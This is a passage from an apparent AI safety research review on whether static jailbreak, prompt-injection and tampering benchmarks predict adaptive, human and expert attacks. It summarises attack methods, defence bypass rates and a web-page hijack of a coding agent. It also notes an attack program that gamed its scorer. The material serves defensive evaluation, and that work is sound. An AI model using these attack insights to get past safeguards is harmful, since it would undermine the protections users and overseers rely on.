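Tampering attacks also differ from one another. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 in two ways that made it about equally harmful. Training on harmful answers disrupted the signal in the model's upper layers that marks a request as harmful, but training the model to take on a new identity did not.

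Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared three ways of altering the weights of a Qwen and a Llama model, each of which raised harmfulness scores close to the maximum of 5. When they added an instruction to reflect on safety before answering, the Qwen model's score fell from 5.0 to 1.0 if reinforcement learning had made it harmful, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 if it had learned from harmful examples. They conclude that models trained on harmful examples hardly respond to reflection. The Llama results don't fit this conclusion well, since the two scores fell by similar amounts, from 5.0 to 2.7 and from 4.9 to 2.5.

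None of these three studies compares tampering directly with prompts. They show that tampering attacks work through more than one mechanism, as do prompt attacks, so one tampering test is unlikely to predict every prompt attack. A tampering test could still give an upper bound on the damage from prompts. Fine-tuning can do more damage than a prompt even if the two work differently, provided that it removes whatever the prompt would have bypassed.

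### Nine jailbreak models, and one base model

Unlearning tests measure whether a model still knows something, whereas most evidence about refusals concerns whether it will comply. To study refusals, Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine public variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of which were designed to refuse harmful requests. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the best prompt attack. Nine models were too few to settle the question, because even an observed correlation of 0.6 would have had a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 0.9.

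The bound did better, holding for eight of the nine. The exception was an "uncensored" model its developer had tuned to comply with everything. The bound also failed for the original Llama model in the biology experiment, where the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. Neither model had a safeguard for fine-tuning to undo. The bound also did not generally hold against Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation, although tampering results correlated well with Cascade's success.

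All of these models descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the 65 in the main experiment are mostly successive checkpoints from eight training runs. If the 65 models were independent, a bound that held for 64 of them would suggest a failure rate below about 7%. But if each method's checkpoints provided no more evidence than a single model, a failure rate of up to 31% would be compatible with the bound holding for all eight methods. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the data points aren't independent and report no formal significance test for the correlations.

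*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the base model matters. The study gave 150 small models the same safety training and measured how often each jailbreak prompt avoided a refusal. These rates correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run (the long initial training on general text), and at 0.811 between models pretrained on the same data in separate runs. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a run and 27% of pairs from separate runs. Che and colleagues' models differ in their unlearning methods but all share one pretraining run, so a relationship between tampering and prompt attacks that holds for Llama 3 might not hold for Qwen or Mistral.

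### Later tests

No later study appears to have repeated the full comparison on other base models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the largest tampering study since then, ran nine tampering attacks on 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models but no prompt attacks. It tuned each attack over 40 trials and rejected any setting that lowered the model's score on a general test by more than 10%. The worst StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.74 for every model, and for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The scores of these undefended models were so close together that the test could hardly rank them.

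Milder tampering showed clearer differences between some models. After an attack with fewer training steps and only 2% harmful data, a Qwen model with the Booster defence scored 0.07, while no defended model scored below 0.82 after the full-strength attack. This fits Che and colleagues' finding that pruning and harmless fine-tuning were among the better predictors. Hossain and colleagues did not check whether the differences under mild tampering match those under prompt attacks.

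Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tried new prompts on unlearned models, including some that Che and colleagues had released. On a Llama 3 model with ELM unlearning, one simple change to the prompt raised the WMDP-Bio score from 33% to 54%. The best prompt attack in the earlier study had reached only 38% with ELM, far below the new result, while tampering had reached 71%, which is still above it. On a circuit breaker model, none of the new prompts got above 33%. The gap between the two methods was therefore 21 points under the new prompts, compared with 5 points under tampering (71% for ELM and 66% for circuit breakers). The two studies may have used different versions of these models, so the comparison is rough.

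The bound may fail for models that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text, so a tampering test would have given an unusually low bound. Yet they answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An attacker who already has the passage gains less from the model, but a search tool could supply it automatically. Adding circuit breakers made the models resist such prompts, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

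## Do static jailbreak benchmarks predict adaptive attack success?

A fixed set of attacks often ranks ordinary models in roughly the same order as an adaptive attacker. It is much less reliable for judging defences, because a defence can block those attacks while leaving the model almost as easy to break as before. Researchers encountered this problem years before the first chatbot jailbreaks.

### The precedent in image recognition

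An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. The usual attack follows the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the classifier's output. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a single conference. Seven relied on hiding or scrambling the gradient, so the usual attack failed even though damaging changes still existed. Attacks designed to get around this broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

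Hidden gradients also undermined a cheap metric. CLEVER, a score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates how far an image can move before its label might change. In outline,

safe distance = lead of the correct label / steepest gradient nearby,

where the steepest gradient is estimated from a random sample of nearby points. Goodfellow (2018) objected that some defences make this estimate meaningless. If a network rounds its input first, its output changes in steps, like a staircase. The gradient is zero on each flat part, so nearly every sampled gradient is zero and the estimated distance is infinite, even when the next step is very close. CLEVER's designers later extended the score to such networks by using a smooth approximation of the rounding.

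Researchers responded by testing defences with adaptive attacks, but many of those attacks were too weak. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and some put a filter in front of it. Two others run a secret check, such as whether the model can still repeat a hidden word after reading a suspicious text. The original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero, based on fixed prompts or general-purpose attacks with small budgets.

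Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and often a description of the defence. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning (which trains an attacking model by rewarding its successes), a search in which a language model keeps rewriting the best prompts so far, and human attackers. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

Their attacks succeeded at least about 90% of the time against ten of the twelve defences. They succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, and just over 80% of the time against Data Sentinel, one of the secret checks. The attacks beat circuit breaker training, which Beyer and colleagues also studied, on every request in a public set of harmful requests.

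An attack program can exploit a flawed scoring method as easily as a defence can. While attacking one defence, the reinforcement learning program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. The repetition made the model likely to echo the phrase but was not evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

### What the fixed attack predicted

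Nasr and colleagues published directly comparable results for seven of the defences. They used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent handles email, travel and chat tasks while reading text that may contain an injection. AgentDojo supplies a fixed attack template. The search attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario. Each cell below gives the percentage success rate of the fixed template, then that of the search.

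| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 100 | 0 / 75 | 35 / 100 | 5 / 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 / 99 | 0 / 47 | 28 / 99 | 1 / 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 / 95 | 0 / 69 | 25 / 100 | 4 / 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 / 90 | 0 / 81 | 31 / 94 | 6 / 94 |
| PIGuard | 0 / 71 | 0 / 49 | 1 / 61 | 0 / 64 |
| PromptGuard | 26 / 94 | 0 / 75 | 35 / 99 | 4 / 95 |
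| Model Armor | 28 / 90 | 0 / 56 | 33 / 82 | 4 / 82 |
| MELON | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 23 / 95 | 0 / 84 |

Across all 32 combinations, the rank correlation between the two rates is about 0.75, which may be enough for a rough ranking. But 18 of the 32 would have passed a 5% limit on the fixed attack's success rate, and the search broke each of those 18 at least 47% of the time.

The correlation also depends on whether the comparison is between models or between setups of a single model. With no defence, the fixed attack ranks the four models in the same order as the search, apart from a tie at 100%. Across the eight setups of each model, the rank correlation is 0.83 for Gemini, 0.39 for Llama and 0.32 for MetaSecAlign. It is undefined for GPT-5 Mini because the fixed attack failed every time, even with no defence. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time with no defence, and its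 success rate with a defence ranged from 47% for Spotlighting to 81% for Protect AI.

MetaSecAlign is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist injections. The training reduced the fixed attack's success from 35% to 5% but the search's success only from 100% to 96%. PIGuard, a partial exception to this pattern, nearly eliminated the fixed attack's success and did better than most defences against the search, but agents using it completed far fewer ordinary tasks, down from 74% to 39% for Gemini.

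These correlations are rough. Nasr and colleagues did not set out to rank the defences, and they believe attacks with a larger budget would also have succeeded against GPT-5 Mini at a high rate. If every success rate were near 100%, a static score could at best predict how many queries an attacker needs. The median successful search took 13 queries on unprotected Gemini and 110 on GPT-5 Mini with MELON.

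Google had reported a similar pattern five months earlier. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues found that several defences reduced the success of fixed attacks but were much less effective against adaptive attacks. Google therefore runs adaptive attacks continuously against successive versions of Gemini.

### The human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections for AgentDojo tasks, watched the agent respond and tried again. They were not told which defence was in place, if any. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

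The search attack and the competition shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, and at least one person succeeded on each. That comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people may have tried a scenario while the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

The competition's own success rates are a poor measure of how well the defences work. In 17 of the 30 comparisons between a defended and an undefended version of the same model, a larger share of submissions succeeded against the defended version. Filters probably don't make models easier to attack. The prizes rewarded the shortest working injection, which gave people who had found one a reason to keep submitting variations of it.

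### Controlled comparisons on the same requests

The search in Nasr and colleagues' study used hundreds of times as many attempts as the fixed template. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026), a smaller study, used the same 300 harmful requests for both tests and gave the attacker only ten attempts. It tested two small open models with no defence and with each of three defences. The self-reminder restates the model's safety rules after the user's message, spotlighting marks that message as data, and the layered defence combines both with a check of the answer. Another small model wrote the attack prompts and revised them based on the replies.

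| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, static | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The rank correlation between the static and adaptive results is 1.0 for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama (1.0 and 0.67 using Kendall's coefficient). These figures are based on only four setups, but the correlation across all eight rates is about 0.95, almost the same as Beyer and colleagues found for plain requests across model families.

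The exception is the pair of single defences on Llama. Their static test results differed by only three requests out of 300, which could easily be chance. Bayoumi and colleagues say the test put the two in the wrong order, but it would be fairer to say that it couldn't separate them. That is still a serious failure for someone choosing between them, because the attacker broke spotlighting almost twice as often as the self-reminder.

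Static results were even less informative for stronger models. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 21 scenarios, such as persuading an agent to reveal a password or accept a bad paper. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered everything it had tried, while the defender started afresh each time. After one round, attackers had succeeded in 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%, which the later version of the paper revised.)

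Results from the first round suggested that Gemini was the weakest, but this was based on about three successes in 315 battles. The order of the other two was still uncertain after 15 rounds.

A single ranking may not mean much here anyway. The conference abstract reports a Kendall's W of 0.21 across scenarios. W measures how far several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. If m scenarios each rank the models, the average rank correlation between two scenarios is

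(mW − 1) / (m − 1),

which is about 0.17 for 21 scenarios. Some of that disagreement is noise, since each model faced only 15 battles per scenario, but the largest differences held up in bigger samples. In one follow-up with 60 battles per model, attackers got the password from Opus 38 times, GPT-5.4 14 times and Gemini 12 times. In the paper-reviewing scenario they succeeded 47 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Opus. A static benchmark that happened to contain more scenarios of one kind could reverse the order of the models.

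*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a revised version of the study of Claude models mentioned earlier, compares classes of attack on the same 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates and an adaptive tree search both broke Fable 5 less often than Opus 4.8. But the tree search succeeded about 50 times as often as the templates on Opus (8.5% against 0.17%) and about 140 times as often on Fable (5.0% against 0.04%).

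Much of Fable 5's advantage under the search came from not replying. Across the search and a one-shot persuasion attack, it answered 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among answered search attempts, the success rates were similar, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The gap was larger for persuasion, at 0.7% and 3.1% of answered attempts. A static score might therefore predict the search result because both reflect how often a model doesn't reply, but fail to predict how often attacks succeed when it does.

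### Learning from replies, or just trying again?

An adaptive attacker can make more attempts than a static benchmark does and can learn from each one. A static score should predict the effect of the extra attempts fairly well.

Bayoumi and colleagues separated the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of seeing the model's replies by hiding the replies from the attacker on a sample of 100 requests to Qwen. With no defence, the static test succeeded on 33 requests, ten attempts without the replies succeeded on 70, and ten attempts with the replies succeeded on 72. With the layered defence, the figures were 11, 41 and 48. Most of the increase therefore came from repeated attempts, which may be why the static results ranked the setups so well.

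In early experiments on 100 harmful prompts, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that an attacker that revised its prompt over ten turns did worse than would be expected from repeating its first turn ten times. The attacker's instructions had not yet been optimised, so this result may show only that a poor attacker learns little from its failures.

In a control experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues found that an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles. Without that history, it won none of 36, although it still had 15 attempts.

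The results may differ because first attempts succeeded at different rates. The small models that Bayoumi and colleagues attacked failed on 4% to 34% of static prompts, so repetition alone was likely to produce successes. Jain and colleagues' defenders almost never failed in the first round, so an attacker had to find a new attack. The floor effect is also strongest for models that rarely fail at first.

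### Old attacks and new ones

*AutoPI* (2026) points out that a static benchmark measures resistance to a fixed selection of attacks. Those attacks may still be new to the developers of the defence being tested. How well the results predict adaptive attack success should depend on which attacks were selected and on whether the developers had seen similar ones.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, ran the same defences against an older set of fixed attacks, a new fixed set and an adaptive attacker. The attacks were pop-ups on web pages that an agent was browsing. The older pop-ups stated the malicious instruction openly, while the new ones looked like ordinary notices. These are the results for four defences of an agent that sees both a screenshot and a list of page elements:

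| Defence | Older fixed set | New fixed set | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD, smaller version | 0.0% | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| WARD, larger version | 0.0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 0.0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 0.0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

For three of the four defences, new pop-ups revealed most of the weakness even when they weren't adapted to the defence. They weren't enough for SnapGuard, which relies mainly on how visually complex a screenshot is, because most of the new pages happened to trigger its alarm. The adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked and could change the page's appearance as well as its wording.

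Across all eleven defences for this kind of agent, the rank correlation with the adaptive results is about 0.57 for the older set and 0.70 for the new one. For agents that see only a screenshot, the new set's correlation is 0.94 across ten defences. The older set's correlation is surprisingly high given that four defences score zero on it. This is because three of those four were the hardest to break, though adaptive attacks still succeeded against them 74% to 92% of the time.

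Benchmark results also depend on which model the attacks were written for. Jain and colleagues saved the prompts from 62 successful battles and replayed them. The prompts worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% of trials on the other two. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks found against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. GPT-5.4 will therefore look very safe on a benchmark of attacks developed against Gemini, partly because those attacks weren't designed to break it.

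Human-written attacks also lose their value as tests when they are reused unchanged. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks saved from a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The paper's own attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes and build on one another's best attempts, could still reliably make models follow injected instructions, including models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. Its success rate rose considerably when the agents were more capable.

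### Cautions about the size of the gap

Kurakin and colleagues changed the attacker's goal as well as the attack. Their injections asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, such as recording a health measurement during a request to book a tutor. They wanted to test whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source, without crediting it for recognising a dangerous request. That is worth measuring, but a model that follows a harmless injection may still refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger. Better attacks therefore don't fully explain why their results differ from those of older benchmarks.

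*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the success rate of the best attack on each defence, averaged across defences, for a small Qwen model. The average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But He and colleagues measured the static rate on 420 cases and the adaptive rate on 40 that they had selected for being vulnerable, because running every adaptive attack on all the cases would have cost too much. Suppose a static attack breaks 20% of 400 cases, and a tester picks 40 of them, including 20 that the attack broke. The same attack would score 50% on the smaller set without any adaptation. He and colleagues would need to report the static rate on their 40 cases to show how much of the difference came from the attack.

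Adaptive attacks can also do worse than static ones. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to generate new injections for a given agent and defence, using only six rounds of revision and a report of which injections succeeded. On an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. But against some weaker defences, the new injections succeeded less often than the fixed template. AutoDojo requires every injection to differ from its starting examples, so it can't reuse a known attack that works, as a real attacker could. The adaptive side of a validation study should therefore include the static attacks and count a success when either kind works.

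A defence with a low static score can also hold up under adaptive attack. CaMeL, one of the defences that Ma and colleagues tested, tracks where information came from and limits what the agent may do with it. Rewording an injection doesn't change its source, so CaMeL remained effective under the adaptive attack, although agents using it completed fewer ordinary tasks. On Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so even a defence that did nothing would have scored close to zero.

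### Why the correlation breaks for defences

The results fit together if a static score combines two things: a model's general resistance to harmful instructions and its resistance to the particular attacks in the test. An adaptive attacker can avoid the second kind by finding a different attack. Suppose the two kinds vary independently between systems, with standard deviations σ(general) and σ(specific), and that the adaptive result depends only on general resistance. Ignoring noise, the correlation between the two tests is then

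σ(general) / √[σ(general)² + σ(specific)²].

Ordinary models from different developers vary widely in general resistance. If general resistance has a standard deviation of 1 and resistance specific to the benchmark's attacks has a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is 0.98. It falls to 0.71 if developers have trained their models on those attacks to such different degrees that the specific standard deviation is also 1. Several defences on one model share most of their general resistance. With a general standard deviation of 0.2 and a specific one of 1, the correlation is about 0.20.

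This would explain why the fixed AgentDojo attack could rank four undefended models but was much less informative about the defences on Llama. It is also an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people use it as a target. Even an honest developer who tries ten defences and publishes the one with the lowest static score has selected partly for resistance to the benchmark's own prompts.

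Zhang and colleagues showed the effect of training directly on the test by training the larger version of WARD, a model that flags malicious pages, on their own attack pages. The attacks' success rate fell from 87.0% to 0% on one kind of agent and from 91.5% to 0% on the other. But the share of harmless pop-ups that WARD flagged rose from 1.1% to 76.7% in one case and 38.9% in the other. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general, a flaw that would have been missed if only attack success had been measured. They do not report how the retrained version performs against new adaptive attacks.

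The high correlations in Beyer and colleagues' study are compatible with this, for two reasons. Plain harmful requests contain no jailbreak for a developer to recognise, so a model can acquire less resistance specific to them than to a set of known attacks. And most of the study's comparisons were between models, or between copies of a model given different amounts of the same training, where general resistance probably varied considerably.

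Beyer and colleagues also used less tailored attacks than Nasr and colleagues did. In Beyer and colleagues' tests, circuit breaker training made a Llama 3 model harder to break, and the inexpensive metrics tracked that improvement. But Nasr and colleagues overcame the same kind of training on every request, using attacks designed with a description of how it worked.

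## Do cheap tests predict what human experts can extract?

Programs generated most of the attacks described so far. Skilled people can drop a strategy that isn't working and think of another, spread a request over many turns so that no single message looks alarming, and judge whether an answer would help a criminal. This makes expert elicitation more realistic than a fixed set of prompts. But it is expensive, and it is hard to repeat because a second team would try different things and the result depends heavily on who takes part.

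### Thirty minutes with a chat window

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Li, Han and colleagues (August 2024), was an early comparison of human and automated attacks. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, gave experienced red teamers 240 harmful requests and four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Up to three people tried each request separately, each with at most 30 minutes and access only to a chat window. Reviewers and GPT-4o checked the apparent successes. The published collection contains 537 successful conversations and 2,912 prompts, about five per conversation.

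Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences. They took the automated-attack results for the fourth, Cygnet, from its developers' paper.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | People | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR (circuit breakers) | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 min |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 min |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 min |
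| Cygnet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% | 16.5 min |

Automated attack success rates were a very poor guide to how often human attackers succeeded. Li and colleagues warn against using them as a proxy for human success, and point out that Cygnet looked safer than RR under automated attack, but humans broke it more often.

Automated attacks and people ranked the four defences more similarly than that warning suggests. Only Cygnet and RR change places, so the rank correlation between the combined automated attacks and people is 0.8. This is weak evidence, because a random ordering of four defences would do at least as well one time in six, and Cygnet's automated figures come from a different set-up. The three defences that Li and colleagues tested both ways fall in the same order. But the automated attacks broke RR on 20 requests and LAT on 24, a difference that could easily be chance, while people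 broke LAT far more often than RR.

The last column shows why time per success needs care. People broke LAT more often than RR, yet their successes against LAT took longer. An average over successes ignores the time that attackers spent failing. Suppose that ten people attack model A and all succeed in 20 minutes, while one of ten succeeds against model B in five minutes and the other nine give up after 30. Model B has the shorter average, but the ten people spent 275 minutes on it for a single success. A fairer measure is

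cost per success = total time or money spent / number of successes.

The study's human attackers could hold a conversation, while its automated attacks had to work in a single message, so some of the gap may come from the extra turns rather than human ingenuity. Later work supports the idea that turns matter. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed frontier models for Cisco and found that the models ranked differently under single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Automated attacks have also improved since the original study, as Nasr and colleagues' search attack showed.

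Red teamers' knowledge of the subject matters as well as their skill at jailbreaking. Li and colleagues asked red teamers to recover biology knowledge that a developer had tried to remove from a model. They spent 240 hours on 43 questions and recovered answers to 51.2% of them, compared with 25.6% for six automated attacks combined. None of the red teamers had technical experience in biosecurity, and Li and colleagues suspect that extracting highly technical knowledge may require a specialist.

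### What it costs to break four frontier models

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July, measures robustness in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They call a combination a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

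The technical report also gives results for the same 360 requests with no jailbreak. Each model received every request ten times, and a request counted if at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

| Model | Plain requests answered, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks, of 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, of 500 expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
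| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Grok 4.5 scores as the weakest model on plain requests, and the rank correlation between these scores and the cost of a successful attack is about 0.83. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol get the same score, even though one was broken for $278 and the other withstood every attack. Sending 3,600 plain queries to each would therefore not help a buyer choose between them. This is the floor effect again, here hiding a large difference between frontier models.

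Another inexpensive metric does somewhat better. Timm and colleagues recorded how often the developer's service blocked a plain request before the model wrote anything. In nine of the 20 model-domain pairs (four models, five domains), the service blocked at least 80% of plain requests, and random search found no universal jailbreaks. In the other eleven, the service blocked fewer than 40%, and random search found universal jailbreaks in eight. The three exceptions all belong to GPT-5.6 Sol, which evidently has defences that the block rate doesn't measure. Nobody chose this metric in advance, and pairs from one developer aren't independent, so it needs testing on other models. The link is at least plausible, because a developer that filters a domain closely enough to stop plain requests has probably also trained the filter on disguised ones. However, Goodhart's law would apply, since developers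 could easily raise the block rate by blocking obvious wording.

The cost figures also depend on choices of method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts the price of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. The technical report also gives a more elaborate estimate of $206, which includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and discounts near-copies. The announcement describes the $58 attack as drawing harmful information from every domain, whereas the technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in one domain, and reports no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The order of the models stays the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

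For the two models that resisted all 1,000 random combinations, $14,200 is a lower bound calculated from that result. It doesn't apply to attackers who use other methods. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they consider particularly effective against the most robust models.

### Did the expert find different weaknesses?

On the leaderboard, 6.3% of random combinations and 77% of an expert's were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The random rate therefore underestimates the expert's success by a factor of about 12 for Grok 4.5 and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

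The expert mostly succeeded on the same models and domains as random search, though. Across the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of random and expert combinations have a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

I would expect a lower figure from an expert with a free hand.

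The expert used the same 67 techniques as the random search, spread the choices evenly over 23 basic strategies, and tailored nothing to a particular model. The 0.93 figure therefore shows that an inexpensive random search can predict what an expert does with the same tools, but it doesn't show that the search would predict an attack the expert had to invent.

### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute measures attacks by the hours of expert work they take. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months.

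A thirtyfold difference between topics is a problem for any cheap score that averages over them. The FAR.AI results also suggest that topics differ, since random search found no universal jailbreak in biology even for the two weak models. A refusal rate measured on a general set of harmful requests could therefore understate a model's robustness in biology and overstate it everywhere else.

Davies also tested whether a model's capability, a cheap metric that people may use without noticing, predicts its resistance to jailbreaks. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to break.

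### Public competitions

Gray Swan, the company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, collects human attacks through public prize competitions. In the competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Gray Swan counted 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke anything. A small team drawn at random from all the participants might well have reported that a model was secure. A low success rate per attempt can also still produce many breaks when many people attack. If participants had divided their messages evenly between the models, a 0.3% rate would still have meant more than 600 breaks.

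These competitions seem well suited to provide ground truth for Gray Swan's own benchmarks of chemical and biological safeguards, which also cover dozens of models. But the company uses attacks from the competitions in its tests, so a high correlation between the two might partly reflect shared attacks. A fair comparison would use a benchmark built from earlier competitions to predict the results of a later one, on models new to both.

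Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret by emailing it. None succeeded. That is encouraging, but participants averaged only about three attempts each against one target, which is a very different test from a specialist spending a week on it.

### A score of 0.00% and a working attack

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. In its automatic mode, a classifier checks each action so that the user doesn't have to approve it. Before making this mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models.

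Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 in this mode. His blog post, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), reports that a request to summarise a website led the agent to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of runs. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that different versions of the attack succeeded in three of five, three of five and four of five runs. With so small a sample, three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, but not with a rate near zero.

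The two results are less contradictory than they look. Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence, so the commissioned test is closer to 72 observations than to 720. Zero successes in 72 independent scenarios would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%, and that limit would apply only to scenarios of the same kind. Trajectory Labs had also optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against the automatic mode, while Rehberger targeted the system as it stood.

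The commissioned test also had a floor effect. Even with the classifier off, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test could hardly measure how much protection the classifier added. In a more revealing test from the same announcement, Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions, and the classifier missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

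People also disagree about whether the two tests measured the same thing. Willison accepts a reader's objection that Rehberger's attack is not a classic prompt injection, because the model never treats the website's text as its user's instructions. The attack works through the environment where the agent runs its code. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the behaviour is working as designed.

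If the objection is right, the 0.00% figure may be accurate for the attacks it covers, but it was a poor guide to whether a web page could take over the agent, which is what a user would want to know. Other low scores for the same model had the same limitation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero over 129 browser scenarios with the automatic mode on, and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test. Several cheap metrics can agree because they all leave out the same kind of attack.

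### Covert tests by the US government

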